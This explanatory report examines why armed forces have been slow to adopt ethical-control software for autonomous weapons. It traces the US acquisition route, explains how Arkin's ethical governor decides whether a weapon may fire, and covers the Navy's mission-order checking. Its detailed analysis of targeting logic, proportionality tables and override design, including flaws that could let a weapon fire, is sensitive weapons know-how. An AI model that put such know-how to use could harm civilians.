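# Why armed forces have been slow to adopt ethical-control software for autonomous weapons

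## What ethical-control software is and how research reaches a weapon

Ethical-control software checks a weapon's planned actions or mission orders against legal and ethical rules, and can block any that break them. Researchers have been building it since the mid-2000s, some with US military funding. The best-known example dates to 2006, when Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, submitted a proposal to the US Army Research Office and received $300,000 over three years, according to *Communications of the ACM*. Arkin's group built the ethical governor, a module that sits between a robot's decision to fire and the weapon and lets only permitted shots through. The group published on the governor in 2009, and Dennis and Fisher (2018) note in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that the field generally credits the group with the first implementation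 of ethical reasoning in a machine.

That was about seventeen years ago, and no public record shows such a module in regular use on a fielded weapon, meaning a weapon that operational units have for actual use and not just for trials.

Armed forces may have been slow to adopt ethical-control software partly because it isn't good enough and partly because they don't want a weapon that can block an order to fire. But some military technology fails to reach units even when it works and commanders have asked for it, so the explanation should also include the ordinary route from laboratory to weapon. The route described here is the American one, because US agencies paid for much of this research and publish a good deal about how they buy weapons.

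### The rules the software has to apply

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A ship's gun qualifies if, once a sailor has switched it to automatic, it fires at an incoming missile detected by radar without anyone choosing that target. A guided missile that steers itself to an aircraft the pilot has picked does not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on lethal autonomous weapons classes such "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because a human selected the target.

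Every weapon, autonomous or not, falls under the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law), the international rules on how war may be fought. The two rules that matter most here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, so a drone may strike a tank but not the bus full of villagers behind it. Proportionality bans attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, so a commander may not bring down an occupied apartment block to kill one rifleman on the roof.

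Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when and how its members may use weapons. They are often narrower than the law. A patrol may have orders to shoot only if someone shoots at it first, although the law would let it attack any enemy soldier it meets.

These rules make different demands on a program. Distinction is largely a problem of perception, such as telling a tank from a bus through smoke. Proportionality requires forecasting civilian harm and weighing it against military advantage, though the two share no unit and the law gives no number for "excessive". Rules of engagement most resemble ordinary programming, since a staff officer can often write them as conditions (this area, these hours, only under fire), but they change from mission to mission and somebody has to keep loading the current ones. Arkin's prototype addressed only part of the problem. Dennis and Fisher point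 out that his group assumed the robot could already tell targets apart accurately and supplied that information in advance in its test scenarios.

### What ethical-control software is not

Ethical-control software runs on the weapon and can stop a shot, unlike written principles. The Pentagon has ethical principles for AI, and in a 2021 memo its leadership set out six responsible AI tenets for building and using military AI. These guide the people who design, buy and test systems, but an engineer could follow every one and still deliver a drone without such software.

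Ethical-control software also differs from having a human approve each shot, which depends on that person's judgement and on a working link to the weapon. Militaries want autonomous weapons partly for places where the enemy jams that link, and there the software would have to do the checking alone. US policy does not rule this out. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains as human decisions about how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, not manual control of it. The two safeguards can also work together. Arkin's design includes an override that lets a human overrule the software, whether it has blocked or permitted firing.

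Ordinary safety interlocks are harder to separate from ethical control. An interlock keeps a naval gun from firing while it points at the ship's own mast, or keeps a bomb from arming until it has fallen clear of the aircraft. It mostly protects the force's own people, and it responds to one or two physical quantities regardless of what the target is. Ethical-control software needs information about what the target is and who is near it. A block on firing into a given set of map coordinates works just like an interlock, but if those coordinates enclose a hospital, it also enforces the principle of distinction. A count that includes such simple blocks will find far more ethical control in service than one limited to modules that analyze targets.

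### From research grant to issued weapon

The Pentagon sorts its research and development money by type of work. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on research budgets lists the early categories as basic research, applied research and advanced technology development. Together they make up "science and technology", which took $18.9 billion in fiscal year 2025, or 13 per cent of the total. Work at this stage can be funded without anyone promising to buy the result. Research offices, such as the one that sponsored Arkin, choose which projects receive grants. Laboratories and other research organisations choose which of their own projects to propose, senior officials review the lists, and Congress votes the money.

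A separate funding category pays for components and prototypes. Within it, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, runs several schemes. The aim at this stage shifts from testing whether an idea is sound to testing whether it is useful to a force in the field.

Next, a military customer has to write a requirement, a formal statement of what a system must do that serves as the basis for buying and testing it. For 22 years, a joint process called JCIDS governed how requirements were set. In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered an end to JCIDS and returned the job to the individual services, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. A service that wanted an ethics module could now ask for one on its own authority.

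The requirement then needs money. The service writes the purchase into its five-year spending plan, the Program Objective Memorandum. The Pentagon's comptroller oversees the resulting budget, and Congress appropriates the funds. A purchase with an approved plan and its own line in the defence budget is a programme of record. A programme manager runs it and answers to a portfolio acquisition executive, a title the U.S. Air Force gave its executives in July 2026. Hegseth described the portfolio acquisition executive as "the single accountable official" (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). Under the Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, these executives may move money between efforts and quickly adjust a system's features. An official with those powers could add a module that vets targets, or remove one to meet a deadline.

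Developers test the system first, and operational testers then try it in conditions closer to combat. Lawyers review the weapon against the law of armed conflict. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, three senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The service then issues the weapon to units, trains the crews and pays for upkeep. Ethical-control software would need continual updates because protected sites move and rules of engagement change, and an updated system may need testing again.

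Real programmes overlap these steps or take them out of order, and they are slow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that major programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. That average covers ships, aircraft and missiles, so it is a poor guide to how long a software module must take. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has told its components to prefer a separate software pathway, with shorter requirements documents, for the software parts of weapons. A module could also arrive as an upgrade to a weapon already in service. Such upgrades got $51.8 billion in fiscal 2025, more than any other category in the research and development budget, but the offices spending that money already have weapons to look after and plans for them.

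### The valley of death

Pentagon officials and their critics call the hardest stretch of this route the "valley of death". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the research under secretary uses the phrase for the barriers between the research laboratory and full-scale deployment in the armed forces. Much of the difficulty is that different offices control the money for research and the money for purchases, and they work on different schedules. A grant pays for a result and then ends. A purchase has to be in a service's plan well ahead, and GAO auditors noted in *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) that almost two years can pass between proposing a project in that plan and funding it. Even if a general loves a researcher's finished prototype, the team may have no funding in the meantime unless somebody budgeted for the next stage before the prototype had proved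 itself.

The Pentagon's structure has the same split. A 2016 law divided one under secretary's job into two, one for research and engineering and the other for acquisition and sustainment. The Obama administration objected that this would create "dysfunctional partitions". Members of Congress who negotiated the law accepted that gaps might open between the two offices, but thought good leadership could manage them and that research needed a bolder culture of its own. The research office still cannot order a service to buy technology. Its officials told GAO of several cases in which commands had asked for technology that was ready, but no service had budgeted for it. They said they have to rely on persuasion in such cases.

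Some kinds of military research have a high rate of adoption. Of the research office's 50 prototype projects in fiscal 2023, 42 (84 per cent) moved into a service's programme of record, as did 11 of the 14 (79 per cent) with results for fiscal 2024. These rates are evidence against the claim that the Pentagon simply lets good research die, but someone in the military wanted these projects' results before the work began. In the largest scheme, the services typically pay at least half the cost, and a single project usually gets between $1 million and $5 million a year. Another scheme answers urgent needs that military commands have already identified. Arkin's grant was $100,000 a year for a proof of concept, less than any of his earlier Pentagon grants, and no service is on record as waiting to buy the result. The prototype figures are therefore a poor guide to the odds for research like his.

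Even production may not secure lasting funding. *From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (2026), Brian Katz's commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a "second valley" between selling the Pentagon something year by year and winning a lasting place in its budget. Katz works for a venture-backed defence company, and such companies stand to gain from the remedies he proposes. His account is still plausible, because new capabilities rarely get new money and so have to displace something that already has a budget and defenders. An ethics module, which adds no range or payload, would be competing with things that do.

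### Five levels of adoption

"Adopted" can mean anything from a grant to use in combat, and arguments about this software go wrong when people slide between the meanings. Five levels are worth keeping apart:

- Funded: a military body has paid for research on the software.
- Demonstrated: the software has worked in a simulation, a laboratory or a trial.
- Required: a military customer has written it into a formal requirement.
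- Fielded: operational units have it on weapons issued to them for use.
- Used: those units run it, switched on, in operations.

Public records show that the ethical governor has been funded and demonstrated. Software does not have to pass through the levels in order, since a command can sometimes pay for limited use of a new system that has no long-term budget. Even when ethical-control software is fielded, it may not be used, because a crew could leave the module off or override it every time.

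The Pentagon uses the word "transition" for the passage of a technology from a research grant to a programme that buys and maintains it. Officials used to count little else as a transition, but since a memo of August 2022 they may also count technology used in industry or at another government agency. Arkin later rebuilt the governor to monitor how Parkinson's patients and their caregivers treat each other. If a company had sold a version of that system, the Pentagon could arguably have counted it as a transition even though it was not used in a weapon.

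### What public sources cannot settle

Armed forces often classify weapon software and much of the information about it. The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that senior US defence officials had not publicly confirmed whether the country has or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. The research budget includes classified funding, and GAO left some programmes out of its detailed weapon assessments because they were classified. The Pentagon must report to Congress every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, but the reports go to the defence committees and the public may never see them.

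Insiders have incomplete information too. One official in the research under secretary's office estimated that the office collects data on only about 70 to 80 per cent of the services' technology projects. When asked whether the Pentagon meant to use the governor, Arkin said he did not know.

A lack of public records is therefore stronger evidence of absence at some levels than at others. Funding and demonstrations usually leave traces because academics publish, and unclassified requirements and budget lines often do too. A setting inside a classified targeting program may leave none, and its makers may never have called it ethical. The public evidence supports only the conclusion that ethical-control software is not known to be in use.

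## How the ethical governor decides whether a weapon may fire

Arkin's group described the ethical governor in unusual detail, publishing its algorithms and the made-up weapon data they ran it on, so an outsider can trace each step of its decision on a proposed shot. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within safe limits. In the robot, the limits come from the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement.

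Roughly, the ethical governor blocks a shot unless the robot's orders call for it and no rule forbids it. If the shot meets both conditions, the governor searches for a way to take it that would cause only tolerable harm to civilians.

### What reaches the governor

The design starts from an armed robot whose own control software takes in sensor data and proposes actions. In the simulations, the robot was an unmanned aircraft that flew a set route and searched for enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks. Any lethal action the software proposes must pass through the governor before it reaches the weapons. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes the governor as largely a "bolt-on component", which suggests that an engineer could add it to an existing robot without rebuilding the rest.

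The governor still depends on the robot's perception system, which is designed to label each object with a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and attach a number λ (lambda) for how certain the label is. Before the mission, someone sets a threshold τ (tau) for each class. If λ is below τ, the robot may not attack, but it can manoeuvre for a better view. The governor can also use outside intelligence from the Pentagon's information network. In 2009 Arkin's group had not yet worked out how to combine that intelligence with the robot's own readings, and expected only that the method would be probabilistic.

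Next, the program's evidence generator turns all this into statements that the rest of the software can use, such as "the target is inside a kill zone" (an area where the orders allow attacks), "the target is a group of soldiers" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It posts them to a shared list called the "evidence blackboard" and rebuilds the list every time the control software proposes an action.

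The papers write the proposed action as ρ (rho), a member of P, the set of everything the robot could do in response to its situation. Within P there is a subset, P_l-unethical, of lethal responses that break the rules. The governor has to ensure that, for any ρ the robot carries out,

ρ ∉ P_l-unethical

If the control software proposes a forbidden action, the governor either holds fire or substitutes an acceptable alternative. It also notifies the robot's planning software, which can then change tactics or the mission plan, and warns the operator which constraint the action would have violated.

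So far this says only that the robot must not do unethical things. The constraints have to supply the content.

### Prohibitions and obligations

Each constraint is a record in a database. Its fields give its type (prohibition or obligation), its origin in the law or the rules of engagement, whether it is currently active, and a short and a long description in English. The last field holds the condition that the computer tests. For the ban on attacking cultural property, that condition is:

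`TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`

"Discriminated" means the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If both statements are on the blackboard, the prohibition applies. The software doesn't use the English descriptions in the calculation, but it needs them later to explain a refusal to a human.

The ethical governor stores constraints from the law of armed conflict in "long-term memory" because they rarely change. Altering them requires special two-key permission. It keeps the rules of engagement for the current mission in "short-term memory". The law supplies only prohibitions, so all the obligations come from the rules of engagement.

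Write the active prohibitions as f₁ to fₙ and the active obligations as o₁ to oₘ, each of them true or false in the present situation. The papers call the first set C_Forbidden and the second C_Obligate. The rule is then:

Permission to fire = (o₁ OR o₂ OR … OR oₘ) AND NOT (f₁ OR f₂ OR … OR fₙ)

The governor allows the weapon to fire only if at least one obligation to fire applies and no prohibition applies.

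That second condition is stricter than the rules for soldiers, who may often fire at a lawful target without orders to fire at that particular one. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, concede that permission alone could conceivably be enough. They require an obligation because every shot can then be traced to an instruction that an operator has read and accepted, which makes responsibility easier to assign. The requirement also makes holding fire the default, so the robot won't fire at a type of target that a staff officer forgot to list.

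The published algorithm applies the rule only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and a human has assumed responsibility. It first checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, then checks the prohibitions and finally the obligations. If a prohibition applies because an enemy has surrendered or is wounded, the software reclassifies that person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take them prisoner.

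In one simulated scenario, the prohibitions alone decide the outcome. The scenario is loosely based on a 2006 report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The simulated aircraft finds enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery inside a kill zone, and its control software proposes an attack. The blackboard lists the target as identified, inside the kill zone and close to a cultural landmark, because the software counts the cemetery as one. The cultural-property prohibition therefore applies, and the governor blocks the attack without considering how many people a bomb would kill.

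All of this takes only ordinary logic, which Arkin and colleagues thought was sufficient because the laws of war and the rules of engagement are fairly clear about what they require and forbid. The researchers would reserve deontic logic, a formal logic of duty and permission, for domains that need deeper reasoning, such as healthcare.

### The proportionality routine

A shot that passes the logical test must also pass a proportionality test run by a component called the collateral damage estimator. The group took its guiding idea from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that attackers must avoid aiming at civilians and also try to reduce the harm they expect to cause.

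The estimator works from what the sensors show of the surroundings, a score from 1 to 5 for the military necessity of destroying the target, and a set of statistics for each weapon. For an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles, the prototype used these:

| Weapon | Effectiveness | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to noncombatants | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
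| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The group invented the figures for the demonstration. The radius for noncombatants is twice that for combatants, so the estimate is more likely to count civilians as casualties.

The routine then searches for a weapon and a release position:

1. Select the most effective weapon for this target.
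2. Go through the release positions from which that weapon would neutralise the target, and discard any that would violate a prohibition, for instance because a hospital lies inside the blast.
3. For each position left, estimate the "carnage", which combines damage to buildings with civilian, enemy and friendly casualties. Keep the position with the least.
4. Compare that carnage with what the target's military necessity allows. If it is acceptable, return this weapon and this position.
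5. If it is too high, or if step 2 left no positions, move to a less effective weapon and repeat. If no weapons remain, return a failure.

After a failure, the governor suppresses the shot and the aircraft continues its mission. The main algorithm from 2009 had no branch for failure and went straight from "optimize proportionality" to "engage target", although according to the accompanying text the governor would hold fire. Arkin and colleagues added the refusal to the main algorithm in a later version.

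Step 4 uses a lookup table. At necessity 1 the governor allows no collateral damage, at 2 it allows low damage, at 3 and 4 medium, and at 5 high, with no upper limit. These values were hypothetical too. In a real weapon, somebody would have to decide how many deaths count as "low" and who may assign a target a necessity of 5.

### A convoy between a hospital and a taxi

The most complete simulated scenario uses every part of the governor. The aircraft carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. Its orders set the military necessity at 2. In the second of its two kill zones, it finds an enemy convoy. A hospital is a short distance west of the convoy, a crowded apartment building is to the north, and a stationary taxi is to the south.

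The control software proposes an attack on every enemy it identifies. The group made it this aggressive to give the governor attacks to stop, but thought a deployed robot would probably have ethical limits in its control software as well as a governor.

The governor first checks the prohibitions. None of them applies, because the convoy is inside the mission boundaries and is neither cultural property nor a hospital. The obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" does apply, so the logical test allows the shot.

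The estimator then looks for a way to strike the convoy, starting with the GBU-12, the most effective weapon. The governor discards one candidate position because it puts the hospital inside the 500-foot circle of building damage, and damaging a hospital is prohibited however valuable the target is. No such prohibition covers the apartment building, but the lookup table allows only limited damage for this target, and wrecking a crowded building would exceed that limit. The estimator keeps searching until it finds a position from which the bomb would hit the convoy without damaging either building.

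The taxi is still within range of the blast, and anyone in it may die. No release position reduces the expected civilian casualties to zero. But necessity 2 allows low collateral damage, so the governor grants permission and the aircraft attacks.

If necessity had been set at 1 instead of 2, the possible deaths in the taxi would have ruled out the bomb, and the routine would have moved on to the Hellfire missiles. Their assumed radius of harm to civilians is only 20 feet, so a missile might well have spared the taxi. At necessity 2 the routine never tests the missiles, because it stops at the first weapon that passes. It picks the least harmful release position for a given weapon, but it doesn't compare the bomb's best result with the missile's. This is a weaker guarantee than the phrase "minimising collateral damage" suggests, though a commander might defend the order of search because the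 bomb's assumed effectiveness is 90 per cent and the missile's is only 20.

The scenario and the project's other demonstrations ran in MissionLab, the Georgia Tech laboratory's own simulator. Arkin (2009) wrote in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, the final report to the Army Research Office, that the project had met all its goals, and he listed videos of the simulations as documentation. The videos show that the program runs and produces the intended answers when given correct facts, which was a real result for a first implementation. But a handful of scripted scenarios can't yield an error rate, and because the group supplied the target information in advance, the aircraft never had to detect the taxi or determine whether it was occupied.

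Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that accurate target discrimination was "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". But they expected machines to become better at it than soldiers eventually, because of faster processing, more kinds of sensor and data from many vantage points at once. Dennis and Fisher found that other ethical reasoning systems also got their evidence from very simple mechanisms, or from an "oracle" that supplied it in the right form. The builders of those systems concentrated on the reasoning that came afterwards.

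### What the operator accepts before a mission

The governor's algorithm will not start until a human has assumed responsibility, and a second program, the responsibility advisor, is meant to ensure that someone does. The advisor is a response to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because someone must be responsible for a war crime, and it would be unjust to hold the commanding officer responsible. Arkin and colleagues thought this problem could be solved by having the people involved explicitly accept responsibility at each stage of a robot's deployment.

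In the prototype, operators log in with their name, military identification number and the date of their latest training, which the program verifies with a server. They pick a mission from a list that a commander has approved. The program then shows them the mission's obligations one at a time in plain English, and they must confirm that they know each one before continuing. After each obligation, the program shows background material, such as news reports of real incidents that raised the same ethical issue, with a summary and the laws that apply.

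Operators are supposed to have learned the prohibitions in training, so the program presents only those added or changed since then. At the end the operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the constraints to the governor.

Beyond ticked boxes, the full design requires explanations of how the mission establishes military necessity, how the robot decides that something is a target, and how it will work out a proportionate response. Responsibility also falls on people who never see the aircraft, such as those who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into a form the machine can use. The group noted that badly worded rules of engagement have already contributed to needless deaths among human soldiers.

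The group tested the advisor by having an experimenter play a naive user on two missions. In the first, the cemetery scenario, the advisor correctly told the user both to fire on the enemy and not to fire on targets near cultural property. The second drew on video of an Apache helicopter crew that shot three insurgents planting a bomb, killing two, and was then told to kill the wounded survivor. Here the advisor correctly displayed the user's obligations towards prisoners of war. The group left it to later experiments to test whether reading such text makes anyone more likely to follow the law.

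### Overriding the governor

During the mission the governor controls a single variable, permission to fire, which is either true or false. An operator's override flips it:

| Governor's setting | Operator overrides? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | Weapon can fire |
| May fire | No | Weapon can fire |
| May fire | Yes | Weapon cannot fire |

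In logic this is an "exclusive or": the weapon can fire when exactly one of the two inputs is true.

A single operator can stop a shot immediately from the console, without first reading an explanation.

The governor makes it deliberately hard to force a shot it has blocked. The software lists each constraint the shot would violate, with the reasons for that finding and any expert opinion on similar cases. The operator can keep asking for more detail, down to a restatement of the relevant law, and must check off each violation separately. Two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must then authorise the override with separate codes. Arkin and colleagues adapted this from an existing safety rule for unmanned weapons, which requires two independent messages in the proper sequence, neither of which may originate on the unmanned platform.

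Once the override goes through, the software logs it and sends a report to US military lawyers and international authorities. The designers hoped operators would hesitate if they knew lawyers would hear about it immediately. They also considered the machine to be an extension of the soldier from that point, rather than an autonomous robot, with the soldier taking on all the responsibility for what it does.

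The case for this override rests on Walzer's view that leaders may break the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe", provided they bear the guilt for it. The group wasn't sure this justified building the override. They generally recommended against using it, and suggested that it might be wiser to leave it out, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing".

Taken literally, the table would also let the weapon fire when both the operator and the governor have refused. Suppose an operator uses the override to cancel a permitted attack, and a moment later a bus pulls up and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, it reverses the governor's refusal, and the weapon may fire. In the accompanying text, the emergency stop simply sets permission to false, which would avoid this, so an engineer building the system would want to follow the text.

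### The ethical adaptor

The governor relies on forecasts that can be wrong, so the last component, the ethical adaptor, takes weapons away from a robot whose attacks do more harm than predicted. The group calls the quantity the adaptor tracks "guilt", but makes clear that it is only a number and that the robot feels nothing.

After each attack, the robot compares the damage it can observe, or that people on the ground report, with the estimate it made beforehand. If the damage is significantly worse than the estimate, the guilt score rises. Criticism from an operator can also raise it. Barring an override, the score never falls during a mission. As the score passes each threshold, the adaptor switches off weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum score it switches off all of them, but the robot can still fly reconnaissance.

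In the example that Arkin and colleagues work through, an unmanned rotorcraft drops a guided bomb, having predicted no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings. The bomb kills two noncombatants and badly damages a civilian building. Each death counts 1 point, the underestimate of casualties counts 50 and the underestimate of building damage 25. A factor of 0.75, for a mission of medium importance, scales down the total:

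Guilt = 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The full formula has a few more terms, including a threshold for each robot, but they make no difference here. A score of 57.75 is enough to disable the bombs, so the aircraft uses Hellfires for its next attack. That attack also kills more civilians than predicted, and the score reaches its maximum of 100. This disables all the weapons until an operator overrides the adaptor or the aircraft returns for a review.

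The group says the weights are placeholders, but with them, nearly all of the 57.75 points come from the bad forecast. If the robot had predicted the same two deaths and the target had been important enough to allow them, they would have added at most 1.5 points. The adaptor therefore does much more to restrain a robot that misjudges its weapons than one that correctly expects to kill civilians. Restraining the second kind is up to the governor and whoever filled in its table. The group also planned to use the review after a mission to turn such misjudgments into new prohibitions for later missions, but had not built that part.

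## The US Navy's own project to check mission orders before launch

At the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university, Don Brutzman, Curtis Blais, Robert McGhee and Duane Davis put the rules into the orders that a robot receives before launch. Arkin's ethical governor instead checks each shot as it comes up. Under the Navy project, called Ethical Control, a planner writes the mission in a form that people and machines can both read, software checks it for gaps and contradictions, and a commander approves it much as they would approve orders for a human crew.

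The approach grew out of the school's work with underwater robots, as Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) recount in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*. In the mid-1990s, its researchers tested a six-foot vehicle, Phoenix, at sea. They had modelled its control software on a submarine's crew, with one layer for the sailors who work the rudders, one for the officers on watch and one for the captain. The captain's layer used a rich form of logic. Phoenix worked well, but the researchers realised that nobody could, in general, prove such a program correct for a given mission. For its successor, Aries, they used a finite state machine, which is a fixed list of steps with fixed rules for which step comes next, so they could go through every possible outcome of a mission in advance.

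Neither robot had any ethical rules. In the early 2010s the researchers decided that larger and more powerful robots would need some, and in 2012 Brutzman, McGhee and Davis described a working controller in *An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking*. Until then a step could only succeed or fail. To support the rules, the researchers added a third outcome, the exception, for cases such as when the robot can't continue a step without breaking a constraint. In an example from *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013), a robot is following an enemy submarine that escapes into a marine preserve, which is off limits. The robot either gives up and returns to base or refers the decision to its commander, as a human submarine captain would.

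### Writing, checking and rehearsing an order

The planner first divides the mission into goals and decides, for each one, what the robot should do next if it succeeds, fails or meets an exception. The order is then written in a structured text format, the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), which has twelve kinds of goal, including search, patrol, rendezvous and attack. Converters can turn it into code for different robots. Brutzman and colleagues argue that if an officer can't follow an order well enough to approve it, the order is probably badly defined anyway. The twelve kinds of goal don't always suit the task well. In their counter-piracy mission, the step for telling friend from foe uses a kind of goal that Davis had defined as collecting samples to test for chemical, biological or nuclear hazards.

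The next step is a consistency check against the Mission Execution Ontology. An ontology is a list of the kinds of things in a subject, with rules for how they relate, written so that a computer can reason from them. An ontology of families might include the rule that nobody has more than one birth mother. If a record gives someone two, the computer can report a contradiction without any other information about the family.

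The Mission Execution Ontology covers missions, goals, constraints and vehicles. A converter breaks each order into short statements, such as "SailorOverboard starts with Goal1", which the computer compares with the rules. Brutzman (2020) lists seven rules for missions in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare*. Some concern structure, such as the rule that a mission must include at least one goal and start with exactly one. Others concern the vehicle, which may take on a mission only if it can accomplish all the goals and identify all the constraints. For example, a drone forbidden to attack hospital ships must be able to recognise one. But Brutzman notes that the ontology's logic can't express these two vehicle requirements, so another program is needed to enforce them.

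In the last step, planners rehearse the order in the AUV Workbench, the school's open-source simulator, which models how underwater, surface and air vehicles move. They can watch a simulated robot carry out the order, look for mistakes that the logic check missed, and revise the order until they are satisfied.

### A sailor overboard

The project has four test missions. In order of difficulty, a robot helps to recover a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracks a lifeboat over the horizon, defends a merchant ship from pirates, and responds to an apparent threat from a hospital ship. The sailor mission involves no weapons, but the complete order is public and short enough to follow step by step. Brutzman (2019) set it out in *SailorOverboard.xml*, with eight goals:

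| Goal | If it succeeds | If it fails | On an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Launch | Go to 2 | Go to 7 | Go to 8 |
| 2. Fly to the sailor's best known position | Go to 4 | Go to 3 | Go to 5 |
| 3. Search for the sailor | Go to 4 | Go to 5 | Go to 5 |
| 4. Track the sailor until safe | Go to 5 | Go to 5 | Go to 5 |
| 5. Return for recovery | Go to 6 | Go to 7 | Go to 8 |
| 6. Halt and prepare for pickup | End | End | End |
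| 7. Halt and deploy a recovery beacon | End | End | End |
| 8. Halt and await further orders | End | End | End |

In goal 2, the drone flies straight to where the crew think the sailor is and has 6,000 seconds (100 minutes) to make contact. If it finds the sailor, it skips to goal 4 and keeps watch; otherwise it moves to goal 3 and searches. If an exception occurs, it heads back to the ship. Every goal has a time limit and an operating area. Because the ship is close by, someone on board can also take manual control or order the drone to keep clear of the rescue.

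Each goal has only three outcomes and no branch leads backwards, so the mission can unfold in only 29 ways before the drone halts. A person could check them all by hand, and a computer can check longer orders. The project's website, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, has a 2020 demonstration by Jon Cefalu of a Python program that exhaustively tests a mission's variations. The project's view of responsibility depends on this kind of testing. Brutzman and colleagues wrote in 2013 that once the testing is complete, a senior mission specialist can reasonably accept legal accountability for errors in the order.

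Suppose a planner adds a constraint that the drone must stay 200 metres from the rescue boat, and assigns the mission to a drone that can't locate the boat. Under the rule about identifying constraints, that drone can't perform the mission, so a full check would reject the order. The planner would then have to find a drone that can locate the boat or drop the constraint.

Or suppose the planner wants a more persistent search and sends the drone back to goal 2 whenever goal 3 fails. If the drone never finds the sailor, it could alternate between the two goals until it runs out of fuel. One of the project's existing queries detects this loop by listing any goal that can follow itself.

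An order can pass the check and still be wrong. In the published file, if goal 4 fails, perhaps because the drone loses sight of the sailor, the drone goes home without searching again. That is logically consistent, but the sailor's shipmates would probably want another search. The file also gives the longitude of the launch area as 121.506, beside a comment that places it at Monterey, almost 122 degrees west. Western longitudes normally take a minus sign, and without one the launch area is off the coast of China. The error is harmless in a demonstration file whose other coordinates are all zero. A logic check won't find it, but an attentive officer or somebody watching the rehearsal might.

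### Orders that allow lethal force

In *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams*, Brutzman and McGhee (2019) attached conditions to particular goals of the pirate mission. The drone finds the merchant ship, photographs the vessels around it and classifies each as friend, foe, neutral or unknown. A human must confirm these classifications before anyone can authorise lethal force. The drone then warns the pirates by loudspeaker, flashing light, siren and radio. It may fire a warning shot only with authority to use lethal force, and it may attack only while that authority still holds. Humans watching the attack can interrupt it.

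In the hospital ship mission, enemy agents sneak aboard the ship and attach devices that imitate a warship's signals. Brutzman and McGhee wrote two alternative orders for a swarm of defending robots. Under the "reflex" order, the swarm detects signals above a set strength, moves in and attacks, damaging or sinking the hospital ship. Under the "ethical control" order, the swarm must also identify the source and get a human to confirm the counterattack. The human doesn't authorise it, so the swarm holds fire and the defenders look for the intruders.

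Brutzman and colleagues conclude from such scenarios that ethical control leads to better warfighting. The comparison is weak evidence for that, since the designers wrote both endings, but it is more useful for showing what a check would have to look for. The attack goal in both orders is labelled "Lethal force authorized", so software that looked only for an authorisation would accept the order that sinks the hospital ship. The other order avoids this because it includes extra steps, which a person had to think of.

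The Naval Postgraduate School's published software doesn't yet check whether a mission order contains the ethical constraints it needs. Its queries list each mission's goals and their branches, find the starting goal and search for loops. The school leaves the check for ethical constraints to future queries, so for now people have to do it by reading the order.

### Checking the order or checking the shot

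The order check runs before launch and needs no sensors. It can find a badly formed plan or, if the vehicle rules are enforced, a robot that is unfit for the mission. It can't account for a taxi that will stop beside the target the next day. An onboard governor could take the taxi into account if the robot's perception system reported it, but the governor examines only the proposed attack, not the rest of the plan.

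Even with the rules written into its orders, the robot must still recognise during the mission when it is about to break a constraint. In the 2013 design, this is the job of the software's middle layer, which maintains the robot's picture of its surroundings. The researchers make the task easier mainly by working at sea, where nautical charts show most structures on the seabed and few civilians are underwater. The project's older web page, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, argues that telling friend from foe is much simpler on the ocean than on land. That is plausible for a submarine hunt in deep water but less convincing for pirates, whose boats may look like fishing boats. For pirates, the designers have a human confirm the drone's identification.

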